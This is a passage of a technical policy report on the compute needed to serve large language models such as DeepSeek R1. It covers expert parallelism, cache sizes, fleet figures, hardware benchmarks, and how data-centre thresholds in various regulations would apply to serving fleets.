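Speed depends on software as well as memory bandwidth. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips has enough bandwidth to write about 1,500 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a Chinese model, at 8-bit precision. Specialised software called TileRT reached 494, and the best conventional software reached only 136 on any chip at that precision. Much of the extra time goes on starting and coordinating thousands of separate calculations.

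### Why efficient serving takes more than 16 chips

Like Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, it uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, and only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters in total. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that a large batch can still require nearly the whole model, because different users' tokens need different experts.

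On average, each expert receives one in 32 of the tokens in a batch, so giving every expert 295 tokens would take a batch of about 9,400 tokens. Sixteen H100s can run the model, but they don't have enough memory to serve that many users at once.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the model, solves this by spreading the experts over many chips. In March 2025, it described using groups of 32 chips to read prompts and groups of 144 to write replies. Each chip in a writing group holds two of these experts per layer, plus one that every token uses, leaving more memory for users' data. The 2025 paper *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* also finds that spreading experts over a pool of chips lets operators use batching to balance arithmetic against memory.

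DeepSeek's figures suggest that a group of chips writing replies handled about 12,700 at once, or roughly 350 per copy of an expert. The group split the replies into two halves so that it could do calculations for one while exchanging data for the other. An efficient installation therefore had at least 176 chips, 11 times the 16 that can run the model.

### The stored context

As a model reads and writes, it saves intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. DeepSeek R1 saves 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number.

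A 5,000-token conversation therefore takes up 0.35 gigabytes, and a 140,000-token conversation takes up 9.8. Sixteen H100s have about 609 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for at most about 1,700 of the shorter conversations or 60 of the longer ones. The number is lower in practice because some chips must hold duplicate parameters.

Batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per user, since each user has a different cache, but the model's design can help. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* finds that DeepSeek's compressed cache allows over 100 times as many operations per byte as the conventional method, so arithmetic can become the limit even during text generation.

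An operator can also move caches to a server's ordinary memory or to disks and reuse them when the same text appears again. DeepSeek reused a cache on disk for 56.3% of its users' input tokens. A facility's disks therefore affect how many people it can serve, although a threshold in FLOP/s does not measure them.

### DeepSeek's fleet in early 2025

DeepSeek published figures for serving R1 and a related model, V3, over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025. It used servers of eight H800s, which are H100s with slower connections.

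| Measure | Figure for 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Servers in use, average | 226.75 (1,814 chips) |
| Servers in use, peak | 278 (2,224 chips) |
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| Input tokens found in cache | 342 billion |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Speed for each user | 20–22 tokens per second |

The average output per chip follows from these figures:

168 × 10^9 tokens / 86,400 seconds / 1,814 chips ≈ 1,070 tokens per second

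This average includes the chips that only process prompts. A server generating replies produced 14,800 tokens per second, and one processing prompts handled 73,700, including cached tokens. At those rates, the day's work needed 131 servers for replies and 95 for prompts, a total that matches the average DeepSeek reported.

A team outside DeepSeek came close to these speeds on rented hardware. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s in which each server could process 52,300 input tokens or generate 22,300 output tokens per second. These servers generated tokens faster than DeepSeek's, at least partly because their prompts had only 2,000 tokens, while the average context in DeepSeek's service was 4,989.

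Even this efficient fleet used only an estimated 10% of its peak 8-bit speed. DeepSeek processed 434 billion tokens without using the cache, which took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP at two operations per active parameter per token. By comparison, Meta achieved 41% of 16-bit peak when training Llama 3. The DeepSeek estimate leaves out some of the work of handling long contexts, but peak FLOP/s is still a poor guide to serving capacity.

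### Chips for a billion users

DeepSeek's output per chip can be used to estimate the needs of a much larger service, in which a billion people use a model of R1's size every day. The estimate assumes the same mix of input and output as DeepSeek's, and peak demand 23% above the average, as DeepSeek's was. The power figures assume 1,500 watts per chip.

| Output tokens per user per day | H800s, average | H800s, peak | Power at peak |
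|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 22,000 | 26,000 | 40 MW |
| 10,000 | 108,000 | 132,000 | 200 MW |
| 50,000 | 540,000 | 660,000 | 1 GW |

Two thousand tokens is about four short replies. Someone who gives a reasoning model hard problems could plausibly use fifty thousand, because these models write out long reasoning before they answer. An updated version of R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per question on a mathematics competition.

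The service would need roughly four times as many chips if its model used four times as many parameters per token. Handling images or video, or replying faster, would also require more chips.

### Throughput in 2026

SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark measures chips from several manufacturers. The table shows its comparison of the GB300 and the H100 running DeepSeek R1, with 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. The totals appear to include both input and output tokens, so output is about a ninth of each figure.

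| Speed for each user | H100, tokens/s per chip | GB300, tokens/s per chip | H100, tokens/s per MW | GB300, tokens/s per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 tokens/s | 739 | 8,703 | 540,000 | 4.1 million |
| 71 tokens/s | 281 | 7,167 | 205,000 | 3.4 million |
| 97 tokens/s | 154 | 5,528 | 113,000 | 2.6 million |

By this benchmark, a GB300 matches 12 to 36 H100s at serving, although it has only about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Much of the difference probably comes from the network, because a GB300 has its fastest connections to 71 other chips, while an H100 has them only to the other seven in its server.

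However, the benchmark's H100s were much slower than DeepSeek's H800s. With the benchmark's mix of tokens and no cache, each H800 would have generated about 400 tokens per second, compared with 82 for each H100 and 967 for each GB300. Some of the gap arises because DeepSeek gave each user only half the speed that the benchmark did. Still, an operator as skilled as DeepSeek might gain only a factor of 2.4 by switching to GB300s, rather than the benchmark's factor of 12.

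A billion users at 10,000 tokens a day each would then need an average of about 44,000 GB300s instead of 108,000 H800s. At the 2,120 watts per chip implied by the benchmark, the GB300s would draw about 94 megawatts. If each GB300 replaced 12 of DeepSeek's chips, about 9,000 GB300s drawing about 20 megawatts would be enough.

Newer hardware and better software keep changing these ratios:

- Ibarra and colleagues analysed CoreWeave's tests of the Vera Rubin, which wrote about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about four times as many at 200.
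- NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises a gain of up to 30-fold over the GB300 for coding agents, which handle very long contexts. On the industry's MLPerf tests, the largest gain was 3.7-fold, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*.
- The GB300's own speed on DeepSeek R1 rose from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens per second per chip between two rounds of MLPerf, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports. The hardware was the same, so the gain came from software.
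- Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that software work raised a newer DeepSeek model's speed on AMD chips more than 100-fold in 26 days. That model had only just come out, so the starting point was unusually low.

A regulator who wanted to limit how many people a facility could serve would have to update any estimate of users per chip several times a year.

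### Why many medium-sized sites can share the work

Like the attempts in reinforcement learning, users' requests are mostly independent, so separate groups of chips can handle them. In NVIDIA's MLPerf results, four racks of GB300s produced about 3.96 times the output of one. Meta's Llama 3 training run became only 1.86 times as fast when Meta doubled the number of chips.

The links to users also don't need to be fast. If a token is about four bytes of text, the replies in the 10,000-token example total 40 terabytes a day worldwide, or an average of 3.7 gigabits per second. One of the 400-gigabit connections that Meta gave each chip in its training cluster could carry about 100 times that traffic.

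Distance adds little delay to a written conversation. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres through fibre and back, and this delay occurs only once per request because the tokens then arrive in a continuous stream. The delay matters more for live speech. OpenAI's GPT-Live can listen and talk at the same time, so users notice even short pauses.

Small sites are at a disadvantage because each needs enough chips for its own busiest hour, while a large site can pool demand from many regions. A site also needs a few hundred chips to serve a model like R1 the way DeepSeek does. Above that size, the main reasons to build bigger are the cost of land, power and staff, and the option of using the same chips for training.

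### What long-running agents change

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program. At each step, it reads everything it has accumulated so far. SemiAnalysis tests this kind of work by replaying real coding sessions, in which the median request has 140,000 input tokens. In principle, the cache can supply 99.2% of them, leaving about 1,100 new tokens to process.

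If the cache is lost, the chips have to read all 140,000 tokens again, about 125 times as many as they read with the cache intact. Moving a 9.8-gigabyte cache over a 25-gigabit-per-second link would take about three seconds, which is tolerable once but not at every step. An operator therefore has good reason to keep each agent at one site, though different agents can run at different sites.

Agents also generate far more text than people in a chat do. At 100 tokens per second, one agent produces 360,000 tokens in an hour. If a tenth of the billion users ran one for an hour a day, these agents would need about 390,000 H800s at DeepSeek's output per chip. The actual number would probably be much higher, because DeepSeek achieved that output while serving each user at only about 20 tokens per second.

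Serving agents faster quickly raises the cost per token because each chip handles fewer tokens in total. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* shows a chip handling 65,387 tokens per second when each user receives 100 per second, but only 3,017 when each user receives 200. Most of the tokens handled are cached input, so these totals are not directly comparable with DeepSeek's output in 2025.

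### How much computing power goes to serving

The best recent figure is for OpenAI, where Epoch AI's estimate of the company's chips at the end of 2025 leaves roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for serving, about half the total. That is about ten times the estimated average of 84,000 for OpenAI's final training runs.

At DeepSeek's output per chip, 870,000 H100s would generate about 81,000 tokens a day for each of a billion users. OpenAI's users probably receive less text than that. The company may use larger models, generate replies faster or keep more capacity in reserve, and it also serves images and video.

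DeepSeek used a higher share of its chips for serving, at least in the pool it described. It used every server in that pool for users' requests at peak times and moved some to research and training at night. If the peak of 278 servers was the whole pool, serving took 82% of the pool's capacity over the day. The company may have had other clusters for training, which would make its overall share lower.

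Other companies' shares may be quite different, and an even split at OpenAI in 2025 may not have lasted through 2026.

### Which thresholds would catch a serving fleet

Suppose a company serves its billion users with 132,000 H100s at 24 sites in one country. Each site has 5,500 chips, a 16-bit peak of 5.4 × 10^18 operations per second and a power draw of about 8 megawatts. The whole fleet exceeds 10^20 operations per second, but each site reaches only about a twentieth of that threshold. The table applies several thresholds to this example, as if each rule were in force where the sites are.

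| Rule or proposal | Does it name serving? | Would it cover these sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order: 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | No, only training | No |
| 2025 export quota: 790 million TPP per country | Yes, in its terms for rented chips | Yes, the total is 2.1 billion |
| Trump's permitting order: over 100 MW of new AI load | Yes | No |
| EU gigafactory tender: 75,000 H100-equivalents at one site | Yes | No |
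| FERC's suggested definition: 50 MW at one site | No | No |
| EU energy reporting: 500 kW | No | Yes, every site |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty: 16 H100s | Yes, existing models may run under monitoring | Yes, every site |

A per-site threshold covers this fleet only if it is low enough to cover thousands of ordinary data centres too. The export quota covers the fleet because it applies to the total number of chips across the country. A limit on the company's total power would also cover it, since the 24 sites together draw about 200 megawatts.

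The shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 applied to serving, but the bill's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second would probably have excluded these sites.

The US limit on the computing power that a data centre can supply to Chinese customers without a licence is low for training but less so for serving. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At DeepSeek's rate per GPU, these could generate 10,000 tokens a day for each of about seven million people.

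Regulators who limit a company's total chips must decide whether to count chips by owner or by user. OpenAI uses Oracle's chips in Abilene, so counting by owner would add them to Oracle's total and miss part of OpenAI's fleet. Counting the chips each developer uses would avoid this, but regulators would need records from every cloud company that rents chips to that developer.

Even an accurate total would not show how the chips were used. DeepSeek moved servers from answering users' requests to research and training every night, and the same machines can generate text for reinforcement learning. A rule that applied only to serving, or only to training, would need hour-by-hour evidence of how operators used their chips.
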